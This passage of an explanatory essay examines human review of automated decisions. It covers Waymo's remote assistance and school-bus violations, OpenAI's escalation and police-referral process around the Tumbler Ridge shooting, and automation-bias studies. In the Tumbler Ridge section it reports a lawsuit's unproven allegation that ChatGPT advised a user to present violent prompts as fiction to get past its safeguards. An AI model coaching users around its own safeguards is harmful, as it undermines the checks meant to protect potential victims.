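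### The moral crumple zone

Waymos had also passed school buses before the Austin worker's mistake. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator, traces those earlier incidents to the software. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid obstructing buses. After an update, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way and drive on. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this fault and had updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025.

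The incidents continued, and by early January the Austin school district had counted about two dozen, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). The NTSB is also examining an incident from 25 March (Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*). In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the software update had worked, because most of the incidents happened after it. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March. The published accounts don't include the number of later incidents that involved a remote worker.

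The trade magazine School Bus Fleet covered the January case under the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), although the board had not determined a cause. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes this pattern, in which people can misattribute responsibility for an automated system's action to a person who had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

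The worker in Austin had little control. Waymo chose the question, the pictures and the rule that a single answer could release the car. It measures its workers on handling time as well as correctness, so they have a reason to be quick. After a mistake, a worker immediately loses the certificate for live work and has to retrain. That is a sensible precaution if the worker was careless, but a confusing question will confuse the next worker too.

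But the car's next move depended on one fact, and the worker supplied it. If the picture plainly showed flashing red lights, it is fair to call the answer a human error. If the picture was blurred and the worker had to choose between yes and no, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the screen. The NTSB's final report may settle this.

The official response also fits Elish's idea less well than the headline does. The NTSB made Waymo a party to its investigation, NHTSA is examining the company's software, and Markey's report criticises the companies. Waymo's description of remote assistance would make it hard to shift the blame to the workers, because if they only give advice and the driving system makes every driving decision, the system decided to pass the bus.

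### Handing control to someone in the car

Many ordinary cars can steer and brake for themselves, but the driver has to watch the road constantly and be ready to take over. Engineers call this Level 2 automation. Waymo classes its system as Level 4, which doesn't need a driver to take over within the area and conditions it is built for.

A driver in the car can see the whole street and brake directly, but she may get only a second's notice after an hour in which nothing happened. A remote worker sees only what the cameras show, but has a specific question to answer and can take several seconds over it because the car handles any emergency braking itself. The car may crash if a driver isn't ready, but a lack of free remote workers is more likely to result in a blocked street.

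The 2018 crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in some ways fits the moral crumple zone more closely. The car killed a pedestrian while the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over, was looking away. Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the company's oversight of the driver and its safety culture among the issues in the case. But the safety driver could have braked, so she had more control over the car than the Michigan worker had over the Waymo.

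Someone at the scene can also take over a Waymo, though not instantly. During the response to a shooting in Austin, a police officer took about 30 seconds to get into a stopped car. While in contact with Waymo, he then took nearly another minute to switch off the driving system and move the car into a garage, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

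Tesla allows remote workers to drive its robotaxis as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a more limited tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, and in February the company said it had never used the tool outside training. Signal delay matters more once a remote worker is driving. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car at 10 mph travels about 1.3 metres.

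## Chatbots that send dangerous conversations to staff

Waymo's cars request help from a person when their software is uncertain, and chatbot companies bring one in when a conversation looks dangerous. Suppose a man tells ChatGPT that he doesn't expect to be alive by the weekend, and ChatGPT replies kindly and gives him the number of a crisis line. A reviewer might not change the reply, but the man may still be in danger, and no person has seen the conversation yet.

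OpenAI sends ChatGPT's replies in dangerous conversations straight to the user without staff approval, and any staff who read the conversation do so later. If the software judges that a user is dangerous or in danger, staff must agree before OpenAI alerts a parent, a friend or the police.

### From an automatic flag to a call to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives the fullest account of the process. Software scans what users write and how they behave, using tools that include classifiers (models that sort text into categories), reasoning models and blocklists. When it flags something, a trained reviewer examines the flagged messages, the conversation around them and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation that leads to a ban, or pass the case on for closer review. After a ban, OpenAI tries to close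 the user's other accounts and block new ones, and the user can appeal.

Staff then investigate a limited number of cases, rating the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

People outside the company therefore hear of a conversation only if the software flags it for staff and the staff then decide to report it. A caseworker in the benefits office can settle the case she receives, but OpenAI's reviewers rely largely on others to prevent harm. They can close an account and alert someone who can intervene in person, but they can't do that themselves.

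OpenAI first described this review publicly in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025). It said that staff who find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others may refer it to the police. Staff did not refer self-harm cases, because OpenAI wanted to respect users' privacy. That autumn the company added alerts for parents, and in May 2026 it added alerts for a contact chosen by an adult user.

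| | Threat to others | Self-harm, adult user | Distress, teenage user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom OpenAI may tell | Police | One adult the user has nominated | A parent with a linked account |
| What staff must find | An imminent and credible risk | A possible serious safety concern | Possible signs of acute distress |
| User's prior consent | None | Nomination, which the user can withdraw | Depends on the family linking accounts |

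The test is looser where a mistake does less damage, in line with the threshold formula. An unnecessary message asking a friend to check in may cause an awkward phone call, while an unnecessary police visit can frighten a household.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how adults can nominate a contact, who has a week to accept. If the software later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may alert the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team then reviews the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, OpenAI sends the contact a short message that self-harm came up, with a link to advice but no transcript.

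Human review is a gate, in Baum and Laux's sense, for the message to the contact, so the contact hears nothing if the reviewers fall behind. But ChatGPT warns the user before any person has looked at the conversation. Someone writing song lyrics about despair could therefore be told that OpenAI may soon text his sister, even if a reviewer dismisses the flag half an hour later.

### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge shooter

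In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Her chats had described scenarios of gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police*. Some of them wanted to, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, which draws on the same report. Edelson is a law firm now suing OpenAI on behalf of victims and their families.

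OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company. CP24 (2026), a Canadian broadcaster, reported that OpenAI had confirmed its staff considered a referral and decided the chats didn't warrant one. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained that staff had not identified "credible and imminent planning" from what they could see at the time.

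On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five children and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. She wounded about two dozen other people. Once her name was public, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account after the ban. Its system for spotting returning offenders had missed the new account.

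The company was also slow to reach the police after the attack. CFJC Today's *Eby says it looks like OpenAI could have prevented ‘horrific’ Tumbler Ridge* gives a timeline from David Eby, the premier of British Columbia. OpenAI met provincial officials on the day of the shooting and again the next day, a couple of hours after the police had named the shooter. According to Particle.news, OpenAI didn't mention the flagged chats at the second meeting. On 12 February it asked the province how to contact the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the RCMP later confirmed OpenAI had reached them only after the shooting.

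A company with users in nearly every country needs to know in advance which police to call. In 2025, the German news site heise online asked in *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* whether OpenAI would alert police where the user lives or police where the company has its headquarters, and how it would know a user's location. In the letter, O'Leary promised direct points of contact with Canadian police.

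The letter also announced looser criteria for referrals. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI can treat the risk as imminent. O'Leary wrote that, under the new protocol, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today. The company also promised to get better at detecting banned users who return, and to periodically check the thresholds its software uses. By April 2026 its public wording had also become firmer, changing from "may refer" such cases to "we notify law enforcement".

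O'Leary dated OpenAI's work with outside experts on the new criteria to "several months" before her letter of 26 February, so at least some of it came before the shooting. If the looser criteria were already in force by the time of the shooting, OpenAI had a closed case that met them. In the letter, she doesn't mention any review of old cases under the new criteria. An organisation that loosens its criteria could apply them to the past year's rejected cases, which would take far less work than reviewing everything again because staff have already narrowed those cases down.

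### The second threshold

Escalation to staff worked in June 2025. The software flagged one account among hundreds of millions, and staff read the chats and discussed what to do. The outcome then depended on the threshold for telling anyone outside the company.

An attack eight months away isn't imminent, so a threshold that requires imminence will exclude most early warnings, however credible. This would matter less if staff kept watching as the plan got closer, but a ban ends the conversations they would be watching. After June, OpenAI's best chance of learning more was to recognise her second account, which it failed to do.

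Repeated refusals could be a further trigger for human review. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI argues that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. This supports OpenAI's defence of ChatGPT's replies, but so many refusals are also a warning sign that software can detect. If many of them came from the second account, a rule that referred any user with, say, 50 refusals for violence to a reviewer could have brought her back to the staff's attention.

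The plaintiffs describe the chats less favourably. CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026) reports that, according to court documents, the shooter played out a school shooting with ChatGPT dozens of times. An amended complaint of 8 December 2026 alleges that ChatGPT advised her to present violent prompts as fiction to get around its safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). If so, her later messages may have looked more like a novelist's, both to the software and to anyone reading a short extract.

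The two sides also disagree about who applied the second threshold. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports on 30 complaints filed in September, which allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the RCMP, but that the public relations and policy team, under Chris Lehane, overruled them. The December complaint alleges two rejections. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision, and says the investigators and the legal department report to him. OpenAI also denies that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was involved or that concern for its image or valuation played a part. No court has ruled on these allegations.

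The answer affects what OpenAI should change. If the investigators thought the case fell below the threshold, the threshold was too high, and the looser criteria address that. If they wanted to call the police and an executive stopped them, looser criteria may not help much, because an executive could overrule the next recommendation. A better safeguard would be to record the reason for each rejected referral and let an outside auditor read it.

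Nobody can be sure that a referral would have prevented the attack. The police would have needed grounds to act on violent chats, and any action they took would have had to remain effective for eight months. JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* reports that the inquest will examine the role of AI, how the shooter obtained the weapons, and what mental health care was available.

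In hindsight, OpenAI should have referred this account to the police, but a threshold for referral has to work for all similar accounts. Suppose one in 50 users with similar chats would go on to attack someone, and a police visit would stop half of those attacks. OpenAI would have to make 100 referrals to prevent one attack, and 98 of the visits would be to people who would never have hurt anyone. If only one in 1,000 would attack, preventing one attack would take 2,000 referrals. Many people would accept 100 visits to save eight lives but hesitate at 2,000. OpenAI hasn't published an estimate of how likely such users are to attack someone, and it may not have enough cases to make one.

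### One minute for each person at risk

The threshold for sending conversations to staff is high because there are so many users. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. In September 2026, in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, OpenAI put its weekly users at 1.2 billion. If the share has stayed the same, 1.8 million people a week have such conversations.

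Spending one minute on each of them would take reviewers 30,000 hours, which is a 40-hour week without breaks for 750 people. In a minute, a reviewer can read a handful of messages. Spending ten minutes on each, which is still short for a conversation that has gone on for days, would take 7,500 reviewers. Neither estimate includes reviewing threats to other people.

OpenAI describes its review teams as small. If 100 reviewers spent ten minutes on each case, they could read 24,000 conversations a week, or 1.3% of the total. The other users would have only ChatGPT's reply and the crisis line. The number of staff would effectively set the threshold for review, as in the benefits office.

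The trusted-contact feature leaves fewer cases to review, because only users who have nominated a contact can trigger an alert. If 5% of the 1.8 million had done so, there would be 90,000 cases a week, which 375 reviewers could handle at ten minutes each. But meeting the target of under an hour also requires enough staff overnight and when an event distresses many users at once, causing a surge like the one that slowed Waymo's workers during the blackout.

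Enrolment also leaves out people with nobody to nominate. OpenAI bases the feature on expert guidance that social connection is one of the most important protections against suicide. By that reasoning, isolated users are at higher risk than average, but they are the least likely to benefit.

### How well the software detects danger

In its published descriptions of the process, OpenAI doesn't say how many dangerous conversations the software misses, what share of its flags reviewers dismiss, or how many cases go to the police. In August 2025 the company admitted that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how severe a message was and so failed to block content, and that ChatGPT's own safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. People in a prolonged crisis are likely to have such conversations.

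OpenAI has published better figures on how ChatGPT replies. In a 2026 test of short summaries that give the chatbot safety-related context, the company found that safe responses improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. These results are useful for users, but a model can answer a suicidal user well without any staff member seeing the conversation.

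Even very accurate software would produce mostly false alarms about violence, because attackers are so rare. Suppose that 120 of the 1.2 billion weekly users are planning an attack, and that the software catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging one in 10,000 of everyone else. It would flag 108 planners and about 120,000 other people, so roughly one flag in 1,100 would be right. If reviewers then dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the correct flags, they would refer about 97 planners and 1,200 other people. Review would make the flags much more accurate, but about 12 in 13 referrals would still concern someone who wasn't planning an attack.

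Cancer registries reveal many of the cancers that breast screening misses. OpenAI has no similar record of the dangerous conversations its system misses, and tends to learn of them when a user's name appears in the news. It could estimate some of these misses by sampling conversations that scored just below the threshold for review, but staff would then have to read more private chats.

### Whether a chatbot company has a duty to warn

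OpenAI asked the court in early December 2026 to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, arguing that it doesn't have a psychotherapist's duty to warn when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. In California, that duty goes back to the *Tarasoff* case of 1976, in which a patient told his therapist that he meant to kill a woman and later did. The hearing on OpenAI's motion is due on 11 February 2027.

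The comparison with therapy partly supports both sides. A therapist knows her patient and has the training to judge a threat, while OpenAI's staff see text from a stranger who may be writing a story. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI also points to more than 10,000 messages in which Van Rootselaar didn't mention the school or any of the plaintiffs, so there may have been no identifiable victim to warn. But OpenAI chose to look for dangerous users, trained people to assess them and set up a procedure for calling the police. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that in another case, over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues it could not have known what the gunman planned. That argument is harder to make about Van Rootselaar, whose account OpenAI's staff had read and banned for violence.

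Making a company liable once its staff have read a threat could encourage it to have them read less. A company with no duty at all could read everything and do nothing. A duty to run a competent detection and review process, whatever it finds, would avoid both problems, but a court would have to decide what miss rate is competent without any published figures for comparison.

### Privacy and people who stop confiding

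Many users object to the review itself. OpenAI's 2025 disclosure that staff might pass conversations to the police provoked anger, Al-Sibai reported for Futurism. In September 2026, two users filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies read millions of private conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. OpenAI is also defending itself against people who say it ignored what it read.

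Besides embarrassing users, a loss of privacy could put them at risk. People tell a chatbot things they haven't told their family, partly because they expect no consequences, and some will stop if they come to expect a visit from the police. They would then lose the replies that point them to a crisis line, and the software would lose the signs it relies on. If one in ten of the 1.8 million stopped confiding, that would be 180,000 people a week. The true number could be much smaller, and some users may confide more because they hope somebody will notice.

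This is a good argument for keeping the police out of most self-harm cases, where a visit from armed officers can make a crisis worse. But keeping them out could harm a user who has not chosen a contact and is a few hours from death. ChatGPT will urge him to call for emergency help, but under the policy OpenAI described in August 2025, the company would not call the police for him.

The argument is weaker when the danger is to somebody else. People who risk only their own lives have a strong claim to decide who is told, and the trusted-contact feature lets them choose someone in advance. A person planning to attack a school is unlikely to nominate a contact, and the children there have no say in that decision. Some disclosure without consent is therefore hard to avoid, and the dispute is about how strong the evidence must be and who should judge it.

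Eby doesn't want companies alone to decide when to report conversations. According to CKOM, he objected that their standards are inconsistent and that they can choose whether to report. Q107's *B.C. premier says OpenAI CEO is prepared to apologize to Tumbler Ridge* reports that he asked Altman to support a federal duty to report with a minimum threshold. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people looking at the safety systems are those who profit from the products.

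A legal minimum would make it harder for a company to put its reputation first, and it would give reviewers who want to call the police a rule to cite. The law would also need to limit over-reporting. If it punished only missed reports, lawyers would advise companies to pass on anything doubtful. In the example above, passing on every real case and a tenth of the false flags would send the world's police about 12,000 reports a week, of which about 108 would concern a real plan. Police forces would then need their own threshold for deciding which reports to follow up.

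## How well people review what a machine sends them

Every trust boundary described so far relies on someone noticing when the machine is wrong. The most encouraging evidence that people can do this comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault gave staff incorrect risk scores.

### Faulty scores at a child-welfare hotline

The hotline's call workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses administrative records about the family to score each report from 1 to 20. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would have to leave home, the screen also displayed a "mandatory" flag. A worker then needed a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation. It later emerged that some database queries had been returning zeros by mistake,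 which made some of the displayed scores too low and others too high.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out the scores the tool should have displayed and compared them with what the workers did. Among reports with displayed scores from 11 to 15, the workers sent almost 60% of the underestimated ones for investigation and about 30% of the rest. Had they simply followed the screen, they would have treated reports with the same displayed score alike. The investigations supported their choices, as investigators opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families they visited, compared with 15% of the others in the same band.

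The workers did take the tool into account. Before it arrived, they sent 58% of the reports that it would have flagged as mandatory for investigation. Afterwards they sent 71% of these reports, although they still sent about 45% of all reports.

They were worse at spotting false alarms. When the fault produced a mandatory flag that the correct score didn't justify, they still sent 57% of the reports for investigation, compared with 66% of all flagged reports. This may be partly because the need for a supervisor's approval made a wrong flag harder to overrule than a wrong low score.

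Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, and the main standard of comparison is the model's own corrected score, which can also be wrong about a child. The workers also dealt with the errors one report at a time. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have noticed the underlying fault if the tool had shown the inputs behind each score.

The conditions also favoured the workers. They knew what the caller had said, they could open the family's records in a separate system where the data was correct, and they had learned to do the job before the tool existed.

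### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

A radiologist checking software that read the same mammogram has much less independent information. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard reporting scale. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each one. Its first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results.

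| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops are probably larger than a clinic would see. The suggestions came from the researchers, not from real software, and almost a third of the last 40 were wrong. Radiologists who saw that many errors at work might soon stop trusting the software.

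AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a later pilot study of commercial software, which Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham published in July 2026. Ten readers assessed 60 mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with the software's marks on the images. On the 14 cancers that the software had missed, the typical reader found 71% unaided but 39% with the software. On the 14 healthy scans that the software had wrongly marked, readers did better with it, correctly clearing 39% instead of 21%.

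The radiologists resisted false alarms but missed more cancers when the software marked nothing, while the hotline workers were better at finding hidden risks than at rejecting false alarms. This difference is most likely due to the information each group had. A hotline worker who sees a low score may still have heard the caller describe a bruise, but a radiologist who sees no marks has only the image. Chen's eye-tracking cameras also recorded slightly fewer and shorter fixations on the cancers that the software had missed.

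This is a concern for the single-reader scans in MASAI, although interval cancers didn't rise in that trial. If the scores made readers less careful, other benefits of the software seem to have made up for it. The software also made errors in 28 of the 60 cases in Chen's test set, a far higher proportion than would occur in a screening programme.

Experience sometimes helps. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as clearly normal without the AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating to 19 of 30 both times. But in Dratsch's study, very experienced readers lost almost half their accuracy.

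### Doctors with a wrong chatbot

Chatbots give advice in fluent prose, which might make a mistake more persuasive than a wrong number on a scale. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 preprint by Qazi and colleagues, tested 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which gave them good reason to be wary. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. The researchers had inserted serious errors into some of the chatbot's advice for a randomly chosen half of the doctors.

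About 70% of the doctors in the trial consulted the chatbot's advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, and those given flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given error-free advice. The chatbot, GPT-4o, is now an old model, but that matters little here because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. A more important limit is that the trial had no group without a chatbot, so it measures the effect of the errors but not whether the doctors would have done better on their own.

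Reviewers who agree with a machine's wrong answer might have made the same mistake without it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed the same lung samples with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and the pathologists gave the same wrong answer in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, they had also been wrong without the AI, so it had turned a right answer into a wrong one only 12 times.

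Although this result is reassuring about automation bias, it also reveals a problem with review. The pathologists working alone were wrong in at least 81 of the 120 readings (about two-thirds) where the AI was wrong, because samples that were hard for the software were also hard for them. An office that estimated its reviewers' error rate from ordinary cases would badly overestimate how many of the machine's mistakes they would catch.

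Evidence from daily work is harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Over more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. They rejected 30% of the positive findings at first and 12% by the second year, while the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have had less time to disagree with it.

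### Why the average result for human–AI teams doesn't settle the matter

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), which researchers would usually call small.

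A well-known trial from the same year fits the pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes how 50 doctors diagnosed written cases using their usual resources, either with or without a language model. The median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model by itself scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The trial is now mainly of historical interest because it used GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI help did improve doctors' diagnoses, though the doctors with AI still weren't clearly better than the AI alone.

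In the meta-analysis, the better party is the one that does better on average over all the cases in an experiment. Escalation depends on who is better on each kind of case, so the meta-analysis doesn't imply that offices should let the better party decide everything. Suppose the benefits office has 1,000 cases, of which 200 are hard.

| Who decides | Easy cases right (of 800) | Hard cases right (of 200) | Total right |
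|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone | 780 | 120 | 900 |
| Caseworker alone | 690 | 160 | 850 |
| Chatbot for easy cases, caseworker for hard ones | 780 | 160 | 940 |

The caseworker is worse than the chatbot overall, yet dividing the cases between them works better than using either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Human-AI combinations did better than either alone where people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people.

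The example assumes that the office has a confidence score good enough to identify the hard cases. It also assumes that the caseworker still gets 80% of the hard cases right when those are the only cases she sees, which is doubtful for reasons given below.

### Dividing the cases or helping with all of them

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, compared these two designs directly. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays and varied whether each radiologist saw an AI prediction, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. They judged the answers against the combined opinion of five senior chest radiologists.

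The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists who took part. When the radiologists saw its predictions, they moved their estimates towards them, but their accuracy didn't improve on average. The predictions made them more accurate when the AI was confident that a patient didn't have a condition, and less accurate when it was unsure. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI wasn't given, did make the radiologists more accurate.

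Agarwal and colleagues trace the problem to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own view. They also treated it as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a faint shadow leads both the radiologist and the AI to put the chance at 30% for this patient. The AI's 30% is higher than the usual 10%, so the radiologist takes it as further support and raises her estimate to, say, 40%, which counts the same shadow twice.

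The same reviewer can give a machine too little weight and also show automation bias. A radiologist can undervalue good predictions for most patients and still follow a bad one for a particular patient. In both cases, she can't tell which predictions to trust.

Given how the radiologists behaved, the best design gave most patients either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who didn't see its prediction. For one common finding, when a missed diagnosis was considered very harmful, radiologists took part in 51% of cases, usually without the AI's prediction. The 51% figure comes from one 2019 AI model, and a hospital with newer software would probably give radiologists fewer cases. But the double counting comes from how radiologists use the prediction, so a better model wouldn't necessarily fix it.

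A second experiment supports dividing cases between the AI and people, but not hiding the AI's prediction from reviewers. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), participants checked facts online with help from AI and made less effort when the AI was confident. According to the 2025 version of the paper, the best policy was to automate the confident cases and send the uncertain ones to people along with the prediction, but showing the prediction added almost nothing once the cases had been divided. Together, the two experiments suggest that a reviewer loses little, and may gain, by judging an escalated case without seeing the AI's answer.

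Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar, who also worked on the X-ray experiment, favour dividing the work in radiology. AuntMinnie's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* describes the proposal, in which AI would handle some cases entirely and a radiologist would handle others.

The main objection to dividing cases between an AI and human reviewers is that nobody checks the cases the AI decides, including those it gets wrong with high confidence. A radiologist who reviewed every case might catch some of these mistakes, even if she was no more accurate on average. How many she caught would depend on whether she had information the AI lacked, as a radiologist with the clinical history does and the hotline workers did. Where the law requires a person to decide every case, an office can't divide cases this way, but it can still have reviewers judge the doubtful ones without seeing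 the AI's answer.

### How escalation changes the reviewer's job

An escalation rule decides which cases a reviewer sees, how many, and in what mix. Each of these can change her error rate, h, which the threshold formula treats as fixed.

*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) examined the mix of cases that reviewers receive. It first tested three standard escalation methods on chest X-rays, using training images of which about 3% showed a collapsed lung. With the threshold set so that the machine kept 90% of all cases, the methods escalated 38% to 48% of the collapsed lungs. A reviewer of the escalated cases would see a much higher proportion of collapsed lungs than her training in an ordinary clinic had led her to expect.

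The researchers then asked 226 members of the public to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. Some participants got an even mix, and others got nine of one kind for every one of the other. Participants classified 79% of the smooth galaxies correctly when 10% of the pictures were smooth, 72% when 50% were, and 62% when 90% were. The same thing happened with non-smooth galaxies, so people did worst on whichever kind they saw most.

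The researchers suspect that participants expected a fairly even mixture and started to doubt themselves after a long run of one answer, as students do when a multiple-choice test seems to have too many Cs in a row. In the uneven groups, the longer the run, the more likely participants were to be wrong when they switched. These were untrained people with no feedback, so the effect may be larger or smaller among caseworkers. But if 90% of the refusals that reach a caseworker are correct, she might start to overturn some just because she has confirmed so many.

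Other research has found the opposite problem. When a target appears in no more than about 10% of images, people miss it more often because they become quicker to conclude that nothing is there. Pesenti and colleagues cite studies that found this among trained airport screeners and in breast screening. What reviewers expect probably determines which problem an office has. The office can at least tell them the true proportion of targets in what they review.

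Rare errors become more of a problem as machines improve, because reviewers get less practice at recognising them. A caseworker who reads 40 drafts a day will see an average of two wrong ones a day if the error rate is 5%, but only one every 25 working days if the rate falls to one in 1,000. This is an argument for escalating only doubtful cases, since reviewers stay alert when more of the drafts they read contain errors.

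#### Tiredness

Reviewers' accuracy can fall within a single morning. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop test in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy mammograms in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning. That would mean about 110 more false alarms for every 1,000 healthy women. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) mentions a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis on a day spent reading 162 cases, compared with a typical load of 50.

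Both papers propose escalation rules that adapt to the reviewer. Mou's rule tracks how often she has recently been right, while Zhang's counts how many cases she has already handled. Each sends her fewer cases as her accuracy drops. Both beat ordinary rules in tests, but the tests used simulated reviewers whose accuracy followed a curve the researchers supplied.

The idea fits the threshold formula, but it would be awkward in a benefits office, where two families with identical claims could get different treatment because one applied at nine in the morning and the other at four in the afternoon. Holding the second claim until the next morning, or giving it to a rested reviewer, would avoid that but cause a delay.

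#### Frequent requests to the user

Coding agents, which write and run software, often ask the user's permission before they run a command or change a file. The user is then the reviewer, and the requests can arrive every few minutes. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93% of these requests.

A developer who has just approved 50 routine commands can easily miss that the next one deletes the wrong folder. Anthropic attributes the high approval rate to fatigue, though the rate alone doesn't prove that users have stopped reading.

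#### Loss of skill

A reviewer can catch a machine's mistakes only if she could do the work herself, and she may get less practice once the machine does most of it. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise this concern about their own positive result. The Allegheny workers who corrected the tool had learned to read a family's records without a score, and nobody knows whether people hired later would be as good at correcting it.

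Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres did without AI before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors may have come to depend on the software, but the study wasn't randomised, so a change in the patients or the workload could also have contributed.

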